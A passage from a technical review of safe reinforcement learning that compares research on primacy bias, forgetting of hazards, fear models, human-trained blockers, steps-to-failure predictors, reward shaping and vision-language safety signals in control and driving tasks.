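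On an island with reliable moves, chance cannot start this process, because the agent learns where a move leads by trying it once. The first underestimate would have to come from the shared weights, and it would then go uncorrected for lack of new samples.

Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely, or with a less reliable memory, but these learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. A reinforcement-learning agent faces the same trade-off when it forgets a hazard, because it then returns both to places it had wrongly learned to avoid and to the water.

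### Overfitting to early experience

Primacy bias can arise without any penalty. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used soft actor-critic to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they stopped after the first 100 transitions, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

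In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether such an agent lacks good data or fails to learn from the data it has. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and freshly initialised networks. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. It also collected its own experience, but the old buffer was clearly good enough to start from.

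In Mani and colleagues' account of the island, by contrast, the agent stops exploring and so never collects the experience it needs. A fresh network trained on the island DQN's buffer should do well if the DQN had the same problem as the running robot, but it would probably fail too if the buffer contained almost no visits to the goal.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically reinitialising some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised soft actor-critic's interquartile mean score (the average over the middle half of its results) from 501 to 656. Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily, more than doubling the score at 32 updates per step. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance, because a reset network needs old experience to relearn the task quickly.

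In one of their examples, which resembles the island, the agent has to swing up a pole and receives a reward only when it succeeds. In a typical failed run, the network's value estimates collapsed to a trivial solution, although about 2 percent of the trajectories in the buffer reached the goal. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. Flat values can therefore persist in a task with sparse rewards even when the agent has reached the goal several times and has never received a penalty. A DQN that only occasionally reaches the goal of the island could also have flat values.

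Recent work has not settled the cause of primacy bias. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning new things, by testing how well it could fit small random changes to its own outputs. In three simulated movement tasks, plasticity declined most early in training. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as the researchers added noise to the agent's observations. In the most difficult settings, however, runaway Q-values did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity.

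Bordne and Biedenkapp also cite Hussing and colleagues (2024), who trace primacy bias to Q-values that diverge early because the agent has tried too few actions, rather than to overfitting. Such divergence would make Q-values too high, the opposite of the error in the island DQN. None of these studies varied a penalty for failure, so they show that early training can do lasting harm, but not whether early penalties do so by flattening Q-values.

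### Resets and cost limits when failures matter

Mani and colleagues tested resets on a DQN that was penalized for failures. Resets made the agent fail significantly more often during training and did not significantly improve its performance. They conclude that resets are too dangerous where failures have serious consequences.

In the experiment with the running robot, a fresh network recovered when given access to the old agent's experience. A reset does much the same thing, but here the fresh network did not recover. This counts somewhat against overfitting as the main reason for the DQN's caution, and in favour of missing experience or a network that has trouble recognising danger from its input. The shared-term example suggests why failures increased. A reset sets all values back to about 0, so untried moves look as good as staying in the loop, and the agent sets out again without knowing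 where the water is. If it then fails several times before reaching the goal, it can end up back in the loop.

A different reset schedule might have worked better. Nikishin and colleagues found that the benefit of resetting depends on how heavily an agent reuses its data, and an agent that makes few updates per step may have little overfitting for a reset to remove.

Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a pen to a given orientation, counting a dropped pen as a failure. They used constrained policy optimization (CPO), an on-policy method that aims to keep the expected cost within a limit at every update. As they lowered the limit to make failures less acceptable, the hand dropped the pen less often but also performed the task less well. With a limit of 0.01, it learned not to move. A limit of 0 produced equally unhelpful policies, so they used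 0.1 in their main experiments.

An episode can contain only one drop, so a limit of 0.01 allows a drop in about one episode in 100. A hand that cannot yet turn the pen reliably can hardly practise within that limit, but it can meet the limit by not moving.

Mani and colleagues attribute the stillness to the lasting effect of early penalties. But the limit applies throughout training, so it could keep the hand still even if early experience had no lasting effect. CPO also learns from recent episodes and does not replay old failures, which rules out one route to primacy bias. Relaxing the limit after the hand has stopped moving would help distinguish these explanations. If the hand stayed still for a long time, the reason would likely be its early experience, or else that it no longer varied its actions enough to discover anything new. If it soon began to practise, the limit would have been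 responsible.

The evidence that early failures lead to flattened Q-values is therefore stronger for some steps than for others. Saunders and colleagues counted failures and confirmed that they are much more common early in training, at least in Pong. The mathematics implies that updates spread through shared parameters, but nobody has measured how far a DQN's updates on failures lower the values of safe cells on the island. Mani and colleagues observed low values and reduced exploration in the same agent, but did not change one to see its effect on the other. Nikishin and colleagues tested whether missing data kept an agent from recovering and found that, in their task, it did not.

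Two tests would supply most of the missing evidence. An experimenter could record the kernel between shore and inland cells during training, which would show how far the effect of one failure spreads. The experimenter could also raise the values of all untried moves by a fixed amount after the DQN has begun to go back and forth. If low values were keeping it from trying those moves, it should start exploring.

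### Forgetting a hazard that the agent avoids

An agent that avoids a hazard stops producing examples of it. Suppose its first 10,000 transitions include 100 failures and it then stays safe. If the replay buffer keeps everything, failures fall from 1 percent of the data to 0.01 percent after a million transitions. A buffer that holds only the latest 10,000 transitions will contain no failures after another 10,000. A network that trains almost entirely on new data can lose what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

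In the shared-term example, the failed move has a value of −1 when the failure leaves the buffer. The agent then practises nine safe moves that are each worth 1. Those updates raise the shared term to 0.85, which raises the failed move's value to 0.35 even though the agent has not tried it again. The move's individual term still keeps it below the safe moves. A network that takes a continuous position as input has no individual term for each position. Neighbouring positions share nearly all its parameters, so training on safe positions can give the dangerous one the highest estimated value.

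*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) introduces Adventure Seeker, a game designed to provoke this problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step equals the position, so it rises towards the right. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends. A good policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

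The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold. With further training, it switched back and forth between this policy and one that always moves right, and the rate of falls levelled off without declining. The shape of the reward makes this error likely. On the hill, reward always increases to the right, and once falls are rare, the network has little data showing where the increase ends.

A DQN also kept failing in Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of its track, so the network has to retain information about four kinds of failure. To check whether off-policy learning caused the problem, Lipton and colleagues repeated both tasks with an on-policy version of the DQN based on Sarsa, which had the same problem.

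### A separate memory for danger

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the fear model. It needs a detector that recognises a failure once it has happened, but no information about which earlier states are dangerous. After each failure, the program puts the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each, and learns to estimate the probability that a state will lead to failure within $k_r$ moves. The DQN then uses the target

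$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $F(s')$ is the estimated danger of the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, $k_r$ was 5 and $\lambda$ was 40. A state with an estimated danger of 0.1 therefore reduced the target by 4, four times the highest reward available in one step.

Danger states always make up half of each batch, so the fear model keeps training on them however rarely the agent fails. Its output is a proximity signal learned from the agent's own failures. This is further evidence that a mark at the moment of failure contains enough information to recognise danger several steps ahead, even when a standard DQN does not retain that information.

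In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, a standard DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps with a few hundred failures.

When Lipton and colleagues first tried a small $k_r$, some Cart-Pole agents continued to fail often. In these runs, the fear model gave a danger above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. In the successful runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these graded estimates gave the DQN a richer signal, and they increased $k_r$ to 20.

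The observation fits the theory of penalties, since a warning after the last safe choice cannot change the outcome. But it comes from inspecting completed runs, not from an experiment that varied only the grading. An agent that survives longer also gives its fear model different data, including states in which it nearly failed but recovered. Those states would receive intermediate estimates, so the graded signal could partly result from the agent's success.

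A later version of the work, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018), argues that a large negative reward doesn't solve the problem for a typical DQN, because its effect disappears once the failures have left the replay buffer. The comparison between agents does not test this claim cleanly, because the agent with a fear model also loses $\lambda$ at failure, while the standard DQN in these tasks loses only its future rewards. A DQN with the same penalty but no fear model would show how much the advance warning adds.

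Forgetting also does not fully explain the fear model's success. Lipton and colleagues tested a DQN that drew failures from the buffer more often, which should help if the standard DQN sees too few of them, but the modified DQN did no better. They conclude that the agent needs a danger zone around the failure. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the standard DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. The standard DQN had not yet learned anything useful to forget, so the fear model's earlier signal must have helped in another way, probably by making learning faster.

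The fear model was also tested in two other games. In Asteroids, it led to fewer failures and more reward. In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for air, it led to more reward but about as many failures. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted failures in exchange for reward, and that $\lambda = 0.5$ may have been too small to discourage this.

A fear penalty can also reduce reward if the best policy has to pass close to a hazard. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that an agent optimised with a perfect fear model loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\epsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy without the penalty spends in the danger zone. With $\lambda = 40$, the guarantee is useful only if that share is small. The maximum loss is 0.04 if the share is 0.1 percent, but at 2.5 percent it is 1, the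 whole range of the reward.

### Penalties without human intervention

Saunders and colleagues ran the most direct test of forgetting. In their main method, a person watches the agent for about four and a half hours, blocks every catastrophic action and replaces it with a safe one. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over. For comparison, they trained other agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked once the person stopped watching.

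Agents trained with penalties alone caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no supervision, but they never stopped causing them in any of the three games tested. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return an agent could earn in an episode, so the continued catastrophes in those games cannot be due to a penalty that was too small. In Space Invaders, the method limited all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.

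To find the cause in Pong, the researchers counted how often an agent under the Blocker's supervision still attempted a catastrophic action. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
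| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Drawn from the policy | 0 | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 |

When the randomness was removed but learning continued, the agent attempted catastrophic actions more often, in about one episode out of 13. Turning learning off reduced the attempts both with and without randomness. The problem therefore came mostly from continued training, and random actions contributed little. Even after the supervised agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When that probability was high, the agent was likely to try the action and receive the penalty again.

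This is strong evidence that an agent can learn a hazard from a penalty and then forget it. It is less certain how far this applies to a DQN, because the Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy method without a replay buffer, and a large buffer should slow the forgetting. Freezing the network works only if the experimenter stops training at a good moment, because an agent frozen while the probability was 0.3 would keep making the mistake.

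Later evidence suggests that forgetting does not depend on hazards or penalties. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an image classifier that already recognised common classes well. As it trained on rare classes, its error on the common ones rose steadily.

One way to prevent forgetting is to keep the memory of danger outside the network that continues to learn. The Blocker did this and stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the player has to escape from a coyote, an early version worked well until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, which let it repeat an easy level and collect more points. The Blocker had been trained on the person's decisions in other positions and apparently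 did not detect the danger there. After Saunders and colleagues corrected mistakes in its training labels and retrained it, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

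## Control and driving experiments that add a proximity signal

The Blocker, the fear model, and the steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues all store what the agent has learned about danger in a second network, but the steps-to-cost model's prediction becomes an extra input that the agent can use or ignore. Adding an input doesn't change the best policy, but adding a term to the reward or the cost can, so an agent trained with an added term may be safer only because it has a different objective.

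### Predicting the number of steps to failure

The island DQN that learned well received the robot's true distance from the water. In most tasks nobody can supply such a number, so Mani and colleagues estimate something similar from experience. At the end of each episode, their program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there until it failed. If a robot hand drops a pen on its 50th action, the state just before that action gets the label 1, and the state nine actions earlier gets the label 10. If the episode ends without a failure, every state gets the label $H_s$, the safety horizon. This is the furthest ahead the model predicts, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task.

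The steps-to-cost model takes a state and outputs a probability $p_t$ for each number of steps $t$ from 1 to $H_s$. Training minimises $-\ln p_\delta$, where $\delta$ is the state's label. Suppose the agent has visited a state ten times. It failed two steps later on three visits, failed five steps later on one, and stayed safe on the other six. The total loss is

$$-3\ln p_2 - \ln p_5 - 6\ln p_{H_s},$$

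which is smallest when $p_2 = 0.3$, $p_5 = 0.1$ and $p_{H_s} = 0.6$. The model therefore learns how often each outcome followed that state in the agent's own past. In practice it groups the steps into bins of four, so the agent receives 10 or 20 extra numbers.

These labels come from failures the agent experiences anyway, so the model adds no new information about the hazards. If the agent learns better with the model, one likely reason is that the labels spread information faster. A single failure immediately labels dozens of earlier states, whereas a Q-learning update passes information back by one move. Another likely reason is that the policy receives the danger estimate as a few separate numbers and doesn't have to extract it from everything else it observes.

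Mani and colleagues train the model on recent experience from several versions of the policy, because episodes from the current policy alone cover too few states and very old episodes reflect behaviour the agent has abandoned. Each update to the model changes the policy's input, which can destabilise learning. With off-policy methods, which update the policy constantly, they had to update the model far less often than the policy.

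### Results on robots and simulated roads

Mani and colleagues added the model to four on-policy methods that constrain a cost and trained each version five times per task. The tasks were turning a pen with the robot hand, driving through simulated traffic, and two from Safety Gym in which a robot avoids hazards while driving to a goal or pressing the correct button. The table gives the results for CPO and their spread across training runs.

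| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand: return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| Hand: dropped pens during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| Goal: return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
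| Button: return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| Button: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |

All four methods performed better and had lower costs with the model in all four tasks, although some differences were tiny. For example, the driving cost of CRPO, a method that alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, fell only from 2,966 to 2,889. Because the spreads are wide, the pattern across methods is more convincing than any single result.

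Task performance usually improved more than safety. The hand's return rose by 73 percent and its failures fell by 28 percent, but it still dropped the pen almost 4,800 times while learning. The model helps an agent make better use of its failures, but it can't learn anything until the agent fails.

In the driving and Safety Gym tasks, the agents' sensors already measured the distance to nearby objects. As in the *ROSARL* experiments, the agents had to learn what those distances meant. The steps-to-cost model made that easier, which supports the view that the agents had trouble representing danger rather than lacking information about it.

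Mani and colleagues also compared different predictions as the extra input. CPO did not improve when the input was a single number, the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy. They point out that CPO's cost estimates already contain this number. The result also suggests that an extra network is not enough by itself. A distribution over steps to failure helped when it was learned only from the current policy's episodes, and helped most when it was learned from several past policies. In the driving task, smaller bins worked better, and horizons beyond about 50 steps brought no further gain.

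To test whether the model had learned about hazards in general or only about one task, they trained it on the button task and reused it on the goal task. Even with the model frozen, CPO learned the new task faster and met the cost limit sooner than it did without the model. A model trained from scratch on the goal task led to better final performance than the frozen one, because the two tasks place their hazards differently. When they continued training the transferred model, final performance was similar to that of the model trained from scratch, and CPO met the limit sooner. Some of what the model learned about danger therefore carried over to the new task, although both tasks used the same robot and sensor format.

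Another test replaced the distance sensor in the goal task with a depth camera or a colour camera. The published table lists reductions in safety cost of about 20, 27 and 30 percent, but its raw figures give about half of that or less. The percentages below are recalculated from the raw figures.

| Sensor | Return, CPO → with model | Change | Cost per 100 steps, CPO → with model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
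| Distance sensor | 6.45 → 11.63 | +80.3% | 1.61 → 1.49 | −7.5% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | +149.7% | 1.91 → 1.66 | −13.1% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | +220.2% | 2.00 → 1.70 | −15.0% |

The model helped more when the agent, like the island DQN, had to find the hazards in an image. This trend is clear for return but less certain for cost, because with the colour camera the spreads in cost were 0.33 and 0.37, larger than the difference of 0.30.

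Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe, and that their method ignores degrees of harm. A light scrape and a fatal crash would each count as one failure.

### Recorded traffic

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested the model in more realistic traffic. They replayed scenarios from two datasets of recorded drives, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan, in a simulator where other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car received 120 distance readings with a range of 50 metres. It incurred a cost of 2 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, or for leaving the road. The researchers trained five constrained methods with and without the model, using four random seeds, and tested them on 1,000 scenarios from each dataset.

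| Method | Waymo success | Waymo cost | NuPlan success | NuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

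Success and cost both improved in only four of the ten comparisons. On Waymo, CPO reached its destination less often with the model, but its cost also fell. On NuPlan, the cost more than doubled for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO, and OnCRPO also succeeded less often. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets.

On the earlier driving task, by contrast, the model raised CPO's success rate from 9 to 47 percent. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suspect that CPO's cautious updates and the model's warnings together make the car too conservative in complex traffic. Another possible reason is that standard CPO had barely learned the earlier task but already succeeded in 88 percent of the Waymo scenarios. The model may help most when a method has not yet learned to interpret its sensors.

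Keswani and Bhattacharyya's significance tests compare policies over the 1,000 test scenarios. They can show that two sets of trained policies behave differently, but they give little evidence about whether another training run would produce the same result.

The results were also mixed when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other. When trained on Waymo and tested on NuPlan, CPO had a lower cost with the model than without it (0.86 versus 2.13) and a slightly higher success rate. P3O's cost was also lower with the model, but its success rate fell from 75 to 56 percent.

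The benefit was clearer with random noise in the distance readings. Standard CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at low noise levels, while CPO with the model stayed below 3. Steering and acceleration also varied less with the model. The model presumably made its predictions from the same noisy readings, so the benefit probably came from steadier decisions rather than better information about the traffic.

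### Rewards that preserve the best policy and rewards that change it

Designers can also put proximity into the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the additional reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

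When the discounted extra rewards are summed over an episode, the potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's behaviour can't change this total, so the extra reward can't make one policy better than another. It can still speed up learning by giving the agent earlier feedback.

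If the potential on the island is −1 in shore cells and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the robot loses 1 point when it steps onto the shore and regains it when it steps off. It therefore loses nothing overall by walking along five shore cells. If the robot instead loses 1 point for every step that ends in a shore cell, it loses 5 points on the same walk, and an inland detour becomes the better route if the robot loses fewer than 5 points on it.

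Potential-based shaping also changes each correct value $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every Q-value in a shore cell rises by 1, because the robot lost a point when it stepped onto the shore and will get it back when it leaves. The cells that the designer marked as dangerous therefore have higher values than before, although the best action in each cell is the same. When the reward contains such a term, the overall level of an agent's Q-values is an unreliable guide to what the agent has learned about danger.

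### A robot arm that cannot observe the obstacles

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) deliberately uses a proximity penalty without this guarantee. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal beyond two pillars. The policy receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. Their layout is the same in every episode apart from a drift of up to 15 mm, so the policy can learn roughly where they are, but it can't observe how thick they are.

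The arm loses 0.2 points for every step its tip spends inside a pillar and 0.05 points for every step of any kind. A reward of this kind gives the arm no reason to keep its distance, because a path that just misses the pillar is as safe as a wide detour, and shorter. Hao therefore adds a penalty called an artificial potential field, which starts 80 mm from the pillar's surface. With a clearance of $d$ millimetres, the arm loses

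$$1.5\left(\frac{80-d}{80}\right)^2$$

points per step. The loss is 0.375 at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface.

Averaged over 30 training runs, the arm's minimum clearance was 47.9 mm with the field and 9.6 mm without it. With pillars of the size used in training, the arm reached the goal without a collision in 94.3 percent of episodes with the field and 92.5 percent without it. When Hao increased the radius of the pillars from 30 to 55 mm, the rates fell to 89.4 and 9.5 percent. The arm's path was about 19 percent longer with the field.

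A larger collision penalty did not reliably produce the same margin. Without the field, the arm's average clearance was 9.9 mm with a penalty of 5 and 17.3 mm with a penalty of 10. The theory of correct values predicts this when the penalty applies only at the surface. The small clearance is therefore poor evidence that the agent failed to learn where the hazard was, because the path it had learned was nearly optimal for its reward.

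The arm with the field was safer, but it couldn't observe the pillars, so it followed the same path whatever their radius. Its clearance therefore shrank by exactly as much as the pillars grew. A conventional planner that received the pillars' positions and radius kept a clearance of about 49 mm at every size.

In another test, Hao added the distance and direction of each pillar to the arm's input. Without the field, this gave no visible benefit. The arm still collided in 83.1 percent of episodes with the thickest pillars, compared with 90.4 percent when it could not observe them. Hao suggests, without testing it, that collisions reduced the reward too little to make a detour worthwhile, so knowing where the pillars were did not help. On the island, by contrast, the agent succeeded only with a distance input.

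The arm also stopped colliding sooner with the field. Its collision rate reached zero and stayed there after a median of 15,000 training steps, the first point at which Hao measured it. Without the field, the median was 127,500 steps, counting runs that never stopped colliding as 150,000.

In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode when the arm hit a pillar. The policy without the field collided in 100 percent of training episodes, so Hao changed the rule to let the arm pass through the pillars. Hao calls these collisions a failure to learn but does not examine the cause. Every straight line to a goal crosses a pillar, so under the original rule an arm that headed directly for the goal would never have reached it.

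The reward may also have encouraged early collisions. In the main experiment, the arm loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. At 0.2 metres it loses 0.25 points per step, including the time penalty, or about 16 points over 100 steps after discounting. If the preliminary runs used the same reward, an arm that had not yet found the goal would have lost less by crashing immediately, for a penalty of 0.2 points. The 100 percent rate could therefore be another case in which the arm scores better by failing, because failure ends the episode.

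### Spreading one stop signal over earlier steps

Feedback can also come earlier without changing the best policy. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. A safety monitor stops each unsafe episode at the first violation, so unsafe episodes have a total cost of 1 and safe episodes have a total cost of 0. The researchers train a network to predict an episode's total cost from the steps so far. They set each step's cost to the change in that prediction and adjust the last step's cost to make the total correct.

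Suppose an unsafe episode has four steps, and the predictions after them are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The steps then receive costs of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. The third step receives the highest cost because the prediction rose sharply there. A step that makes the prediction fall, such as moving away from another car, receives a negative cost.

Each episode's total cost stays the same, so every policy keeps its expected cost. Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies still meet the safety limit and the same one is still best. The argument resembles the one for potential-based shaping, since each prediction is added at one step and subtracted at the next. It applies to undiscounted totals, because with a discount factor below 1, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more.

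They tested the method on highway driving and on a robot arm with a forbidden region, using 5,000 recorded episodes per task. They report that it reduced violations roughly fivefold in both tasks. In the driving task, its return did not differ significantly from that of an agent that ignored safety. The comparison with an agent trained on ordinary stop labels is especially useful because both agents learned from the same recordings with the same algorithm. Both had the same information and, in theory, the same best policy, so the earlier cost signal must have made learning easier.

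Gelo and colleagues also plotted the networks' estimates of future cost on the highway. With ordinary labels, the estimates were high only at the point where the monitor stopped the car and nearly zero elsewhere, even very close to other vehicles. With redistributed costs, they rose gradually as the car approached traffic. This is direct evidence that the timing of the signal from the same failures can determine whether learned values are flat or graded.

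However, the graded estimates are not failure probabilities. In the four-step example, the remaining cost falls from 0.9 before the third step to 0.4 before the fourth, even though failure is closer, because the earlier steps have already received the rest. Gelo and colleagues also caution that the method finds situations that often precede violations but do not necessarily cause them.

A safety signal that rarely changes can cause problems. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) trains walking robots with several networks that each estimate one Q-value for safety and another for energy use. The method lowers the average safety value when the networks disagree about it, to avoid optimistic estimates. It then adjusts the energy value by an amount that depends on the covariance of the two estimates divided by the standard deviation of the safety estimates.

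The simplest safety signal is 1 while the robot is upright and 0 when it falls. Li and colleagues explain that because falls are rare and the signal is otherwise uniform, the networks' safety estimates differ little. Their standard deviation is then close to zero, and dividing by it makes the adjustment unstable. Li and colleagues therefore add the robot's forward speed to the safety signal. This solves the numerical problem, but the signal still doesn't measure how near the robot is to falling, and a high safety value may now only mean that the robot is moving fast. The similarity they describe is between different networks' estimates for the same state, so it is a different problem from the flattening of Q-values across states on the island.

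### Driving without a collision penalty

Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can supply a warning without the designer having to program one for each hazard. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a car in a simulated town with other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. One model compares a view from above with two sentences, one about a clear road and one about a collision. When a detector finds a person, bicycle or other vulnerable road user, a larger model describes the risk in words, and the program compares the camera image with that description. The lower the combined score from these comparisons, the lower the speed that earns the car the most reward. The finished policy drives without these models.

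Huang and colleagues then set the collision penalty to zero and compared three systems, training each one three times. Hitting a vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not.

| Training measure, no collision penalty | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a vehicle collision | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Recent episodes with a vulnerable road user hit | 33% | 34% | 27% |
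| Vulnerable road users hit during training | 556 | 608 | 476 |

ChatScene-PPO rewards smooth driving, and VLM-RL uses only the comparison with fixed sentences. DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest vulnerable road users, but its total of 476 had a spread of 176 between runs, larger than its lead over either alternative. It also hit vehicles more often than VLM-RL. On test routes, its average speed at impact was 0.7 km/h, compared with 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL, which fits a reward that favors slowing down near danger.

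Huang and colleagues conclude that the car learned to avoid collisions through semantic understanding alone. That conclusion is too strong for collisions with vehicles, because ending the episode still acted as a penalty. For pedestrians and cyclists, the experiment isolates the effect of the other rewards, but the car still hit a pedestrian or cyclist in 27 percent of recent episodes, so it learned only limited caution. The experiment also can't show what an agent learns from failures alone, because the vision-language models brought knowledge from outside the task.

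The same study also tested the opposite extreme, a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On test routes, the car trained with this reward averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached its destination. The island DQN also stayed near the start, but here standing still was the best policy because the reward included nothing for making progress.

### Fewer catastrophes without evidence of anticipation

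An agent may have fewer accidents because it recognises approaching danger, because it drives less, or because it keeps a fixed distance from everything. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, checked whether a warning signal came before the collisions. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, without training it further. The score for safe-looking scenes added a bonus to the reward, and the score for dangerous-looking scenes helped adjust the weight the algorithm gave to costs.

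They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the limit. The results varied greatly between environments.

| Environment | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 5 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 10 |
| Bullet car task | 13.2% | 12.7% | 6 |

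The catastrophe rate on MetaDrive Hard fell by 12.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.2 to 21.8). When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with another set of runs, the rate changed by 8.2 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

With CLIP, the car may have avoided some costs by driving less. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6 percent of episodes with CLIP had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent without it. The program was supposed to give the bonus more weight when CLIP distinguished clearly between safe and dangerous scenes, but the median weight was between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. If the score also varied little, the car received nearly the same bonus at every step, whatever was in front of it.

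The score for dangerous scenes could hardly have warned the agent in any case, because the algorithm averaged it over whole episodes before using it, which removed any information about when a danger appeared. The score also had a negligible effect on the weight given to costs. In a racing task, it was equivalent to lowering the cost limit of 25 by about 0.001.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the CLIP danger score gave advance warning of collisions in the same racing task. Using only moments without contact, they checked whether the score was higher when the car would hit a barrier within the next 1 to 40 steps. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before a collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen other moment. A score unrelated to collisions would give an AUC of 0.5. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the score did not rise before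 contact.

An AUC far below 0.5 can still be informative, because a score that reliably falls before a collision could also serve as a warning. The score for safe-looking scenes did tend to fall, as a designer would want. Its AUC was closer to 0.5 after the researchers adjusted for differences between episodes, so part of the effect came from some episodes having lower scores throughout. The danger score's correlation with cost was also almost the same from 20 steps before a contact to ten steps after one, so the score seems to have reflected lasting differences between episodes more than the approach of a barrier.

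Another weakness of the racing task as a test of safety is that a car could reduce its cost by moving less. None of the policies completed even one stage of the route, and average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven.

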